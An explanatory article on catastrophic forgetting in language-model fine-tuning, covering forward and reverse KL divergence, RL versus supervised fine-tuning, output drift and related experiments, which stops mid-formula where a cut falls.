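# Forgetting in fine-tuning, and what self-distillation and reverse-KL training do about it

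## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the two directions of KL divergence

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Fine-tuning means training the network further on narrower material, such as chemistry questions or calls to software tools, to improve it in that area. The model often gets worse in other ways. A model fine-tuned on chemistry may write worse code, get facts wrong that it used to get right, or comply with requests that it used to refuse. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sudden and severe.

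A model forgets when training on a new task takes away an ability or behaviour that the base model had. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under discussion, even if it had already been through several rounds of training, as most models in use have. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the work after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each stage can damage abilities or behaviour that the model learned in an earlier one.

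Since 2025, several research groups have argued that a model forgets less when it learns from text it has written itself, sometimes with a copy of itself as the teacher. Others have found that this can make forgetting worse. Much of the debate uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence has two directions, which behave quite differently as training objectives.

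### What fine-tuning changes

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model produces the answer y to the prompt x. An answer is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

These probabilities, taken over all possible answers, make up the model's output distribution for x. The distribution usually covers many answers, including a few phrasings of a correct solution, some long and some short, and some wrong answers. A task seldom has a single right distribution. Two models can solve the same 90% of problems and still differ greatly in which correct answers they favour.

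Fine-tuning changes the distribution by changing the weights, the billions of numbers that define the network. The same weights compute the answer to every prompt, and no part of them belongs to chemistry alone. Suppose one training step raises the log-probability of a new answer y′ to a new prompt x′. Gradient descent with step size η moves the weights by η∇log π(y′ | x′). To first order, the log-probability of some old answer y to an unrelated prompt x then changes by

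η ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′).

The old answer keeps its probability only if the two gradients are perpendicular. The training loss contains no term for x, so it does not encourage this. Over thousands of steps, the small changes in the old answer's probability may cancel or accumulate.

### From catastrophic interference to Learning without Forgetting

The problem is older than language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment that made it known, published by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it answered them all correctly, and then on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five passes over the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and after 15 the network gave no correct answers from the first set. People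 who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's abrupt forgetting catastrophic interference. French attributed it to "a single set of shared weights", which also lets such networks generalise to new inputs.

Many early remedies tried to reduce the overlap between the internal representations of old and new items, for instance by letting only a few hidden units respond to each item. This helped somewhat, but the networks generalised less well. McRae and Hetherington found that in a domain with a lot of regular structure, a network pretrained on a random sample showed no catastrophic interference afterwards. Language models still forget despite being pretrained on a large part of the internet, though larger models and more pretraining data do help.

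Two methods from 2016 still shape the discussion. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which ties each weight to its old value with a spring. The loss is

L(θ) = Lⁿᵉʷ(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᵒˡᵈ)².

Here θᵢ is a weight, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ (an entry of the Fisher information matrix) estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when that weight changes. The penalty keeps weights that matter to the old task close to their old values and leaves the rest freer to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to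 learn the second. Only the Fisher-weighted penalty protected the first task while letting the network learn the second.

The other method constrains the network's outputs rather than its weights. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) wanted to add new categories to an image classifier whose original training images were no longer available. Before training, they ran every new-task image through the old network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old categories. They then trained the network on two losses at once, one for predicting the correct new labels and a distillation loss for reproducing the recorded probabilities. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network, or a group of them, into a small one by training the small one to match the original's output probabilities. *Learning without Forgetting* used it to preserve a network's own earlier outputs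 during further training. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) calls the old network the teacher and the network in training the student, which are now the usual terms.

Li and Hoiem recognized that the student matches the teacher only on new-task images, which may be a poor sample of what the old task covered. The method still worked well in their experiments, preserving old categories far better than ordinary fine-tuning. Current work on language models has the same weakness, because no one can list everything the base model was able to do.

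### How researchers measure forgetting

The usual procedure is to pick benchmarks that have nothing to do with the new task and test the model on them before and after. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, define two numbers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task. The drop is the fall in accuracy averaged over M other tasks:

drop = (1/M) Σⱼ (accuracy of the base model on task j − accuracy of the fine-tuned model on task j).

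Forgetting and gain on the new task have to be judged together, because a run with a tiny learning rate forgets almost nothing simply because it learns almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate of one supervised method from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, forgetting shrank, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. A fair comparison of two methods therefore measures how much each forgets at the same gain. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* by training dozens of models per method under different settings and plotting, for each level of new-task accuracy, the best score any of them kept on the old benchmarks. For language models, they used six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

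Average accuracy can hide forgetting. If a model loses ten correct answers out of a hundred and gains ten others, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counts losses and gains separately, question by question. A question answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as "backward transfer", an improvement on old material caused by new training. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, object to measuring forgetting by accuracy at all, because a model can lose information without any immediate effect on its score, and can score well while holding outdated beliefs. They define forgetting as a failure of self-consistency. An update makes a learner forget if its later predictions disagree with those it implied before by more than the new evidence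 justifies. Under this definition, exact Bayesian updating never forgets. The definition is cleaner than a benchmark average, but the dispute over self-distillation has mostly relied on benchmark averages, so its results share their limits.

### Destroyed, or no longer elicited

A drop in a benchmark score shows that a model has stopped giving the right answer, but the weights might still produce it under a different prompt or after a little retraining. Early researchers already worried about this. Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed a measure from Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist of memory, and timed how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. They called the time saved "savings", and according to French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, all the speakers there measured forgetting that way. Networks that had failed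 every test often recovered very quickly, but French adds in the later review that subsequent work also found forgetting that could not be reversed so quickly.

Work on language models suggests that capabilities that seem lost after fine-tuning may still be present. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) credits Jain and colleagues with the view that fine-tuning learns only a minimal transformation, a "wrapper", on top of the original capability. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, in *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference* (2024), attributed forgetting to how the model infers which task a prompt calls for. Later papers cite them as finding that a different prompt can recover a lost capability.

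Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, controlled exactly which facts a model had seen by pretraining it on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the facts were gone, they took the model at successive points in this training, gave it one pass over half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts about the second half could not have recovered them from the first. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the version from the end of training. The model had lost the ability to apply stored facts to the question format, which they call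 task alignment.

That is good evidence that the facts survived, but weaker evidence that they were easy to recover, since recovering them took questions about tens of thousands of people. Two papers from late 2026 track the loss over time, and both find that each side of the dispute is right about a different phase.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also used invented biographies. They pretrained a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) on two sets of facts, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers overlapped only with those of B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though no fact from A reappeared in training, and then declined slowly and permanently. Using a minimal model, they traced the collapse to a shift common to all old facts. The internal representations of different people share a component,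 so training on new facts can move all the old representations in the same direction. This shift favours the region of the vocabulary where the new answers lie and hides the answers to A, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with its predictions, and further training reverses it. Small displacements specific to each fact continue to accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When the new answers overlapped with both A and B, the common shift largely cancelled out and only the slow decline remained.

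Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found the same division in an artificial grammar. They pretrained transformers on the full grammar, deleted some of its rules and fine-tuned on what was left. The models soon stopped producing the deleted constructions but kept interpreting them correctly in context for orders of magnitude more steps. The time until the behaviour disappears scales as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which fits a steady push in one direction. The time until the representations decay scales as 1/η², which fits an accumulation of random changes. In a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, French output vanished well before step 100. Until about step 100, the model regained its French at once when French text returned to the training data, but after that its ability to relearn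 fell significantly.

Forgetting seems to begin as suppression and, if training goes on long enough, to end as destruction. Most of this evidence comes from small models and invented data. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation only in limited cases when they tried code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and neither paper establishes how long a full-size model can train before the slow loss sets in. The distinction may not matter much to someone using the model, because the ability is missing either way and a benchmark counts it as forgotten. It matters a great deal for repair, but in safety training suppression is a drawback, because it leaves in place the representations that support the unwanted behaviour.

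### Given answers and the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to fixed example answers, which people or another model have written. If p stands for the distribution the examples come from and D for the collection of prompts, the loss is

L(SFT) = −E[log π(y | x)], with x from D and y from p.

E denotes an average. The loss depends only on the probability of the example answer. Since probabilities add up to one, raising it lowers the probability of other answers, which can include equally correct ones as well as wrong ones.

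Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and scores them with a reward, for instance 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. In the common policy-gradient form the loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues write it, is

L(RL) = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with x from D and y from π.

The advantage A(x, y) measures how much better this answer scored than others to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. To compute the advantage, GRPO, the method most of the studies use, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all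 eight are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Training is on-policy when the current model generates the text it is trained on. RL in this form is on-policy, and ordinary SFT is not. SFT on answers that the base model generated before training is in between, because the answers are on-policy at the first step but become less so as the weights change.

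Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text, rather than to reproduce a single answer. This is a far denser signal than one reward at the end of an answer. In self-distillation, the teacher is either the same model with an advantage the student lacks, such as a worked solution in its prompt, or an older copy of the model, as in *Learning without Forgetting*.

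### The two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same possible answers, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The average is weighted by the first distribution, so swapping the two can change the result. Let p be the target and π the model in training. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), averages over the target's outputs, while reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), averages over the model's own outputs.

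Take a prompt with two possible answers. The target gives each a probability of 0.5, and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

forward KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

reverse KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Forward KL is higher because the neglected answer has half the weight in its average, but only a tenth in reverse KL's. The gap widens as the model gives that answer less probability. When the model's probabilities for the two answers are 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the model drops the second answer, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to ln 2, or 0.69. Reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the model gives some probability to an output that has none under the target.

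This is why people call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The difference shows when a model cannot match its target exactly. Suppose the target puts probability 0.495 on each of two good answers and 0.01 on a bad one. The model can only either spread its probability evenly over the three answers or put 0.98 on the first good answer and 0.01 on each of the others.

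| Option | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all three | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrate on one good answer | 1.59 | 0.63 |

When a model cannot reproduce the target distribution, forward KL favours spreading probability across the target's peaks, even if some of it lands on a bad answer, while reverse KL favours concentrating it on a single peak. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce the target, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the direction affects only how training gets there.

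SFT minimises forward KL, because its loss, the average of −log π(y | x) over the target's answers, equals KL(p ‖ π) plus the entropy of p, which does not depend on the model. On the usual reading of the two labels, SFT should tend to preserve old behaviour, since it penalises a model for losing any peak, and reverse KL should carry more risk of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments and took that result as their starting point.

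The gradient of reverse KL shows its kinship with RL. It is

∇KL(π ‖ p) = E[(log π(y | x) − log p(y | x)) ∇log π(y | x)], with y from π,

which is the gradient of the policy-gradient loss with log p − log π in place of the advantage. A student that minimises reverse KL towards a teacher is in effect doing RL with the teacher's opinion as the reward: an answer that the teacher finds more probable than the student does gains probability.

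For complete answers, the direction of the KL divergence determines where the training text must come from. For single tokens, a researcher can compute either direction on any text, because both next-token distributions are available in full at every point. The direction of KL and the source of the text are therefore separate choices at the token level, though many comparisons change both at once.

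### Reward maximisation as reverse KL

RL on language models often includes a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With π₀ for the base model and β for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise, for each prompt,

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with y from π.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this amounts to minimising a reverse KL. The target is the base model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

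p(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Their appendix proves the case β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β. It takes only a few lines. Solving the definition of p for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log p(y | x) − β log π₀(y | x) + β log Z(x).

Put this into J and write out the penalty as β E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]. The two terms in log π₀ cancel, which leaves

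J(π) = β log Z(x) − β E[log π(y | x) − log p(y | x)] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ p).

Z(x) depends only on the base model and the reward, so whatever maximises J minimises KL(π ‖ p).

Every preference in the target comes from the base model or the reward. For example, suppose the base model gives probability 0.15 to a short correct answer, 0.05 to a long correct one and 0.80 to a wrong one, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.5. Each correct answer's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.4, before rescaling, and the target probabilities become 0.49, 0.16 and 0.35. The short answer is still three times as likely as the long one. Lowering β moves the wrong answer's probability towards zero without changing that ratio.

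RL is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL only when β is above zero. Without the KL penalty, the target is no longer a reweighted base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several if they tie. With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct answer ties, so any distribution over correct answers is equally good, and which one the model ends up with depends only on the course of training. Much of the recent evidence comes from this setting, including the RL experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, which used a plain success reward and no explicit KL penalty. If RL forgets less there, the equivalence alone cannot explain why.

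### KL as a measurement

Papers on forgetting also use KL to report how far a model has moved. Shenfeld and colleagues measure output drift as KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the base model π₀ first, averaged over the new task's prompts. Training does not require computing it. The penalty in J has the same two models in the opposite order. RL with that penalty minimises a third divergence, whose target is the reweighted base model.

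A student can therefore reach a low training objective and still drift far from the base model. Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A student that matches the teacher perfectly has a reverse KL of zero to the teacher, but it has drifted 1.76 nats from the base model. If the teacher had stayed close to the base model, the student could have matched it with almost no drift. The distance between teacher and base model is one of the main issues in self-distillation, where the teacher starts out as the student with something added.

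Sometimes the same expression can be used as a training loss and as a measurement. The distillation loss in *Learning without Forgetting* is, apart from a constant and a smoothing of the probabilities, a KL divergence from the old network to the new one on new-task inputs. It is much like output drift, but covers only the old categories. Li and Hoiem minimised it to protect old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues left drift out of the loss, measured it after training, and found that it predicted how much a model had forgotten on unrelated benchmarks.

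## The view that forgetting depends on how far outputs move

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the distance a model's outputs move on the new task's prompts determines how much it forgets, whichever training method moved them. They also conclude that RL on the model's own answers causes less forgetting than SFT because, among the many solutions most tasks have, RL tends to find one close to the base model. They call this preference for the nearest solution RL's Razor. SFT instead moves the model toward whichever solution its example answers show, which may be far from what the base model already does.

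On this view, RL reduces forgetting only because it keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before training. SFT would cause just as little forgetting if its example answers led to the same output distribution, and RL would cause a great deal if it moved the outputs far. The argument therefore fails if forgetting does not depend on how far the outputs move, or if RL does not keep that movement small.

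### Equal accuracy, unequal forgetting

For their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, on mathematics problems, science questions and calls to software tools. SFT needs worked answers, but the mathematics set contained only final results, so they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right result. This gave them examples for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o supplied the science answers. On mathematics and science, SFT therefore trained the small model to reproduce text from stronger models with their own writing styles, while RL trained it on its own attempts, using a check of the final answer.

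The RL runs used GRPO with 64 answers per prompt and no KL penalty. With a penalty, small drift would have been expected, because the loss would have discouraged drift directly. The search over settings was wider for SFT, covering five learning rates, four batch sizes, two schedules, and one or two passes through the data. A curve was fitted through the runs within two accuracy points of the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both the new task and the old benchmarks. For all three new tasks, RL kept more of the old abilities than SFT at equal accuracy on the new task.

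RL also caused less forgetting than SFT when the comparison was repeated with OpenVLA 7B, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, the new task was to pick up a can from any of 100 starting positions, and the old ability was opening and closing drawers. SFT used ten successful demonstrations per position from another robot model, RT-1. RL used five of the model's own attempts per position in each round, scored only on whether they succeeded, again without a KL penalty.

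Larger models still forgot when trained with SFT on the science questions. Among Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones started with better scores on the old benchmarks, but all three lost a substantial part of those scores when they reached high accuracy on the new task.

Later work on other models mostly agrees that RL causes little forgetting. *GFT* (2026) used the same measure of drift on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. SFT moved the model furthest from the base model and lowered its scores on arithmetic word problems the most, while GRPO kept it close to the base model and largely preserved its abilities. *CFA* (2026) applied RL to four text-only models from two families. The largest fall on any single benchmark was 7.2%, and average scores changed by less than one point. One of the four, the same Qwen 3B model, refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both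 before and after RL on school mathematics. *CFA* found considerably more forgetting in models that also process images, so RL may not cause so little forgetting in every kind of model.

### A task with many right answers

Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy problem, ParityMNIST, because language models are too expensive to train thousands of times and nobody can list all the correct answers to a science question. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs one of the labels 0 to 9. The label counts as correct if it is even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. For a picture of a 3, the labels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all correct, and any way of dividing the probability among them scores 100%.

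The old ability was recognising clothing in FashionMNIST, a standard set of small images. The same network handled both tasks, with one extra input indicating which task to do. They pretrained it on 500 images from each set, drawing each parity label at random from the five correct ones, and then fine-tuned it on parity alone.

Two of the fine-tuning methods were SFT with different labelling schemes. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other picked 0 or 4 at random for each even digit, and 1 or 5 for each odd one. Both schemes are fully correct, but they require the model's outputs to move by different amounts. Suppose a base model gives each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2. If fine-tuning moves it to 0.96 on one label and 0.01 on each of the others, its output drift is 2.08 nats. If it ends with 0.485 on each of two labels and 0.01 on each of the other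 three, accuracy is the same but the drift is 1.44 nats.

The remaining methods were GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, and SFT on a specially computed set of labels. Each method produced about 500 models, which came from 15 learning rates, two schedules, one or two passes through the data, and checkpoints saved during training. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against output drift, the models from all the methods fell along one curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, so drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

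They then tried other explanations on the toy task, fitting a quadratic to each.

| Quantity measured after fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| Output drift, KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| The same two models in the other order, KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
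| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Elastic weight consolidation penalises the Fisher-weighted measure, so that measure's modest score is evidence against the older idea that protecting important weights is the way to protect old tasks. Some networks changed their weights a lot and forgot little, and others did the reverse. The table is much weaker evidence for preferring one order of KL to the other. The gap between 0.96 and 0.93 exceeds the reported error of 0.01, but in practice either order predicts forgetting well.

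Another candidate was the sparsity of RL's updates, since earlier researchers had argued that RL changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed this sparsity to rounding. The usual 16-bit format is too coarse to record very small updates, so many weights don't change. When they trained with 32-bit numbers, performance was the same and the updates were no longer sparse.

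The language models' internal representations changed more under SFT than under RL. Shenfeld and colleagues took models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared which Wikipedia paragraphs had representations close to each other before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. This fits the benchmark results, but damaged representations could be another symptom of forgetting rather than its cause. In the toy task, activation change also predicted forgetting poorly across methods.

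The fit is looser on language models than in the toy task, and other groups have found an even weaker link. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a correlation with no consistent sign. Even the tight fit in the toy task is a correlation, and many of its points are successive checkpoints of one training run.

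### SFT on the closest correct labels

The specially computed labels gave a more direct test. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues found the fully correct distribution over labels closest to the base model's, and drew the SFT labels from it. They did this by removing the wrong labels and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the base model, shown an even digit, gives 0.30 to the label 0, 0.20 to 2, 0.10 each to 4, 6 and 8, and 0.20 to the odd labels together, dividing the even labels' probabilities by 0.8 gives 0.375 for 0, 0.25 for 2, and 0.125 each for 4, 6 and 8. They called this the oracle distribution because it uses knowledge that an ordinary dataset lacks.

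SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL. This is the best evidence for the view, because the two SFT runs that forgot most used the same training method, with the same forward KL objective. They differed from the oracle run only in which correct labels the network saw.

In a companion experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a fresh student on the outputs of a network already trained with RL. The student matched its teacher on both parity and clothing, within noise. This also suggests that, at least in this network, the training method matters little compared with the output distribution it produces.

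No one can compute the oracle distribution for a language model, because there are too many possible answers to list. One can sample from it by drawing answers from the base model and keeping the correct ones, but on hard problems the base model may almost never produce a correct one. SFT pushes the model towards every token in an example, including those where the model was confident of something else. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead left those tokens out of the loss, which removed most of the forgetting. Those tokens are where an example lies furthest from the model's own distribution, so the result fits the drift account, though it does not isolate drift as cleanly as the oracle labels do.

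### Why successful samples lie close to the base model

None of this explains why RL should keep drift small when nothing in its loss penalizes drift. After comparing four training objectives, Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the effect to training on the model's own answers, and they gave a mathematical argument for why that should help.

The argument starts from rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a distribution p and throwing away the wrong ones. Let S be the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability. The answers that survive have the distribution

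q(y) = p(y) / p(S) for y in S, and 0 otherwise.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL(q ‖ p). For a correct answer, p(y) = p(S) · p(y | S), where p(y | S) is the probability of y given that the answer is correct. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives, for any q that is always correct,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | S)) − log p(S).

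The last term does not depend on q. The first term is zero when q equals p(· | S), the distribution of the surviving answers, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The base model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to A and 0.10 to B, which are correct, and 0.40 to C and 0.20 to D, which are wrong. Rejection sampling discards C and D and divides the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.40.

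| Fully correct distribution | A | B | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Everything on A | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Everything on B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The minimum for a model that is never wrong is −log 0.40, or 0.92 nats. Every other row is higher because it also changes the three-to-one preference for A over B, which does not improve accuracy. An SFT dataset in which every answer is B trains the model toward the last row.

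With a reward of 1 or 0, a policy-gradient step raises the log-probability of the model's own correct answers. That is the same direction as an SFT step on the answers that survive rejection sampling from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to describe RL as two alternating projections. A policy, in RL, is a model's distribution over answers. With P* for the set of always-correct policies and Π for the policies the model can represent, each round computes

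qₜ = the member of P* with the smallest KL(q ‖ πₜ),

πₜ₊₁ = the member of Π with the smallest KL(qₜ ‖ π).

The first line is rejection sampling, and the second fits the model to the result. The theorem is that, under suitable conditions, repeated rounds of these two steps converge to the policy in both P* and Π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). RL would then end at the solution closest to the base model, among those the network can express.

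The theorem requires strong conditions. The set of answers must be finite, and the reward must be 1 or 0. The family Π must be convex in a sense that the proof defines using an exponential family, where the log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from the normalising constant. Π must contain a policy that is always correct, and each fitting step must reach its minimum, or the errors across steps must have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form such a family, so real training may miss the closest solution. The proof also requires every policy in Π to give every answer a nonzero probability. If wrong answers exist, no such policy is always correct, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

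There is also a mismatch between the two halves of the argument. The theorem minimises KL(π ‖ π₀), but the drift in the experiments is KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes infinite for a policy that never gives a wrong answer the base model might have given. An appendix to *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) removes the difficulty by comparing policies that succeed equally often but not always. Let z be the base model's success rate and α the new one. The closest policy keeps the base model's relative preferences among correct answers and among wrong ones, and moves only the total from z to α. Any other policy π with success rate α has an additional output drift of

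z KL(π₀⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − z) KL(π₀⁻ ‖ π⁻),

where the plus and minus signs stand for each policy restricted to correct and to wrong answers.

In the four-answer example, the closest policy with 90% success gives A a probability of 0.675 and B 0.225, and has a drift of 0.75 nats. A policy with the same success rate that gives A 0.05 and B 0.85 has a drift of 1.40 nats. Nearly half of that drift comes from a shift in preference between A and B that doesn't improve accuracy.

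### When RL misses the closest solution

The theorem lets each fitting step run to its minimum before the model samples again. RL in practice takes a small step and resamples, and this changes where it ends. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) followed the gradient exactly for a model with one adjustable score per answer. For two correct answers A and B, their result becomes

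rate of change of log(π(A) / π(B)) = a · (π(A) − π(B)),

where a is the advantage that both share. The more probable answer gains on the other until it has almost everything. In the four-answer example, A begins three times as likely as B. By the time the model is right 90% of the time, A is about 12 times as likely, and at 99% nearly 60 times.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, observed this collapse in a small model with three correct outputs trained by GRPO, even when the three started out equally likely. Random sampling gave one output a slight lead, which training enlarged, and nothing in the reward corrected it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show in a model of reasoning strategies that RL with a KL penalty that shrinks towards zero ends with the valid strategies in the same proportions as in the base model,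 as the theorem predicts. With no penalty, RL in their model collapses onto whichever valid strategy was most likely at the start. The main experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, so strictly the theorem does not describe them.

The damage to their argument is smaller than it looks. At 90% success in the four-answer example, the collapsing policy has an output drift of 0.82 nats, close to the minimum of 0.75, while the policy that switched to B has a drift of 1.40. Exaggerating a preference the base model already had adds little KL divergence, because most of the probability was already there, whereas adopting someone else's preference adds a lot. RL may not find the closest solution, but it strongly tends to find a closer one than SFT on text from another author does.

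### Why drift on new prompts should harm old abilities

Output drift is measured only on the new task's prompts, while forgetting is measured on other prompts. A model could in principle change all its chemistry answers without changing the code it writes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why this doesn't happen, though they mention interference between representations and limits on capacity as possible causes. They come closest with an analysis of single training steps in the toy task, which shows when the harm occurs but not why. Steps that caused a larger KL change on parity tended to point more in the direction that increases the loss on clothing.

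Cheng and colleagues derive an explicit link for a simplified model. It first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and its internal features stay fixed while training adjusts the weights on them. The features of the training prompts must not overlap with one another. After any amount of RL, the probability of strategy s on some other prompt x′ is then proportional to

π₀(s | x′) × the product over training prompts xᵢ of [π(s | xᵢ) / π₀(s | xᵢ)]^cᵢ,

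where cᵢ measures how much x′ and xᵢ have in common in the model's features. If training on a single prompt makes a strategy four times as likely there, and the overlap is 0.5, the strategy's weight on x′ doubles before rescaling. If the strategies' probabilities on the training prompts hardly move, those on x′ hardly move either, which is what the drift account needs. But the formula does not determine whether a given movement is harmful. That depends on whether the favoured strategy works on x′. When the two tasks call for the same approach the old one improves, and when training favours only strategies that fail on x′, the model forgets however faithfully it has kept its other preferences.

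*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the ParityMNIST puzzle of how training on only correct answers can cause errors on a task the model had mastered. It uses a simplified setting with two meanings, where M different tokens express each meaning equally well, just as "4" and "four" express the same number. A token's score is the inner product of its weight vector with the prompt, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. The same rule determines the correct meaning in every task, but the tasks differ in their typical prompts and in their teachers, whose answers are always correct but favour some tokens over others.

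SFT has to raise the score of the teacher's favourite wording on the new prompts. It does this partly by adding a multiple of μ, the average new prompt, to that wording's weight vector, although μ has no bearing on which meaning is correct. Starting from a model with no preference between wordings, the average step adds

(η/2) · (ρ − 1/M) · μ

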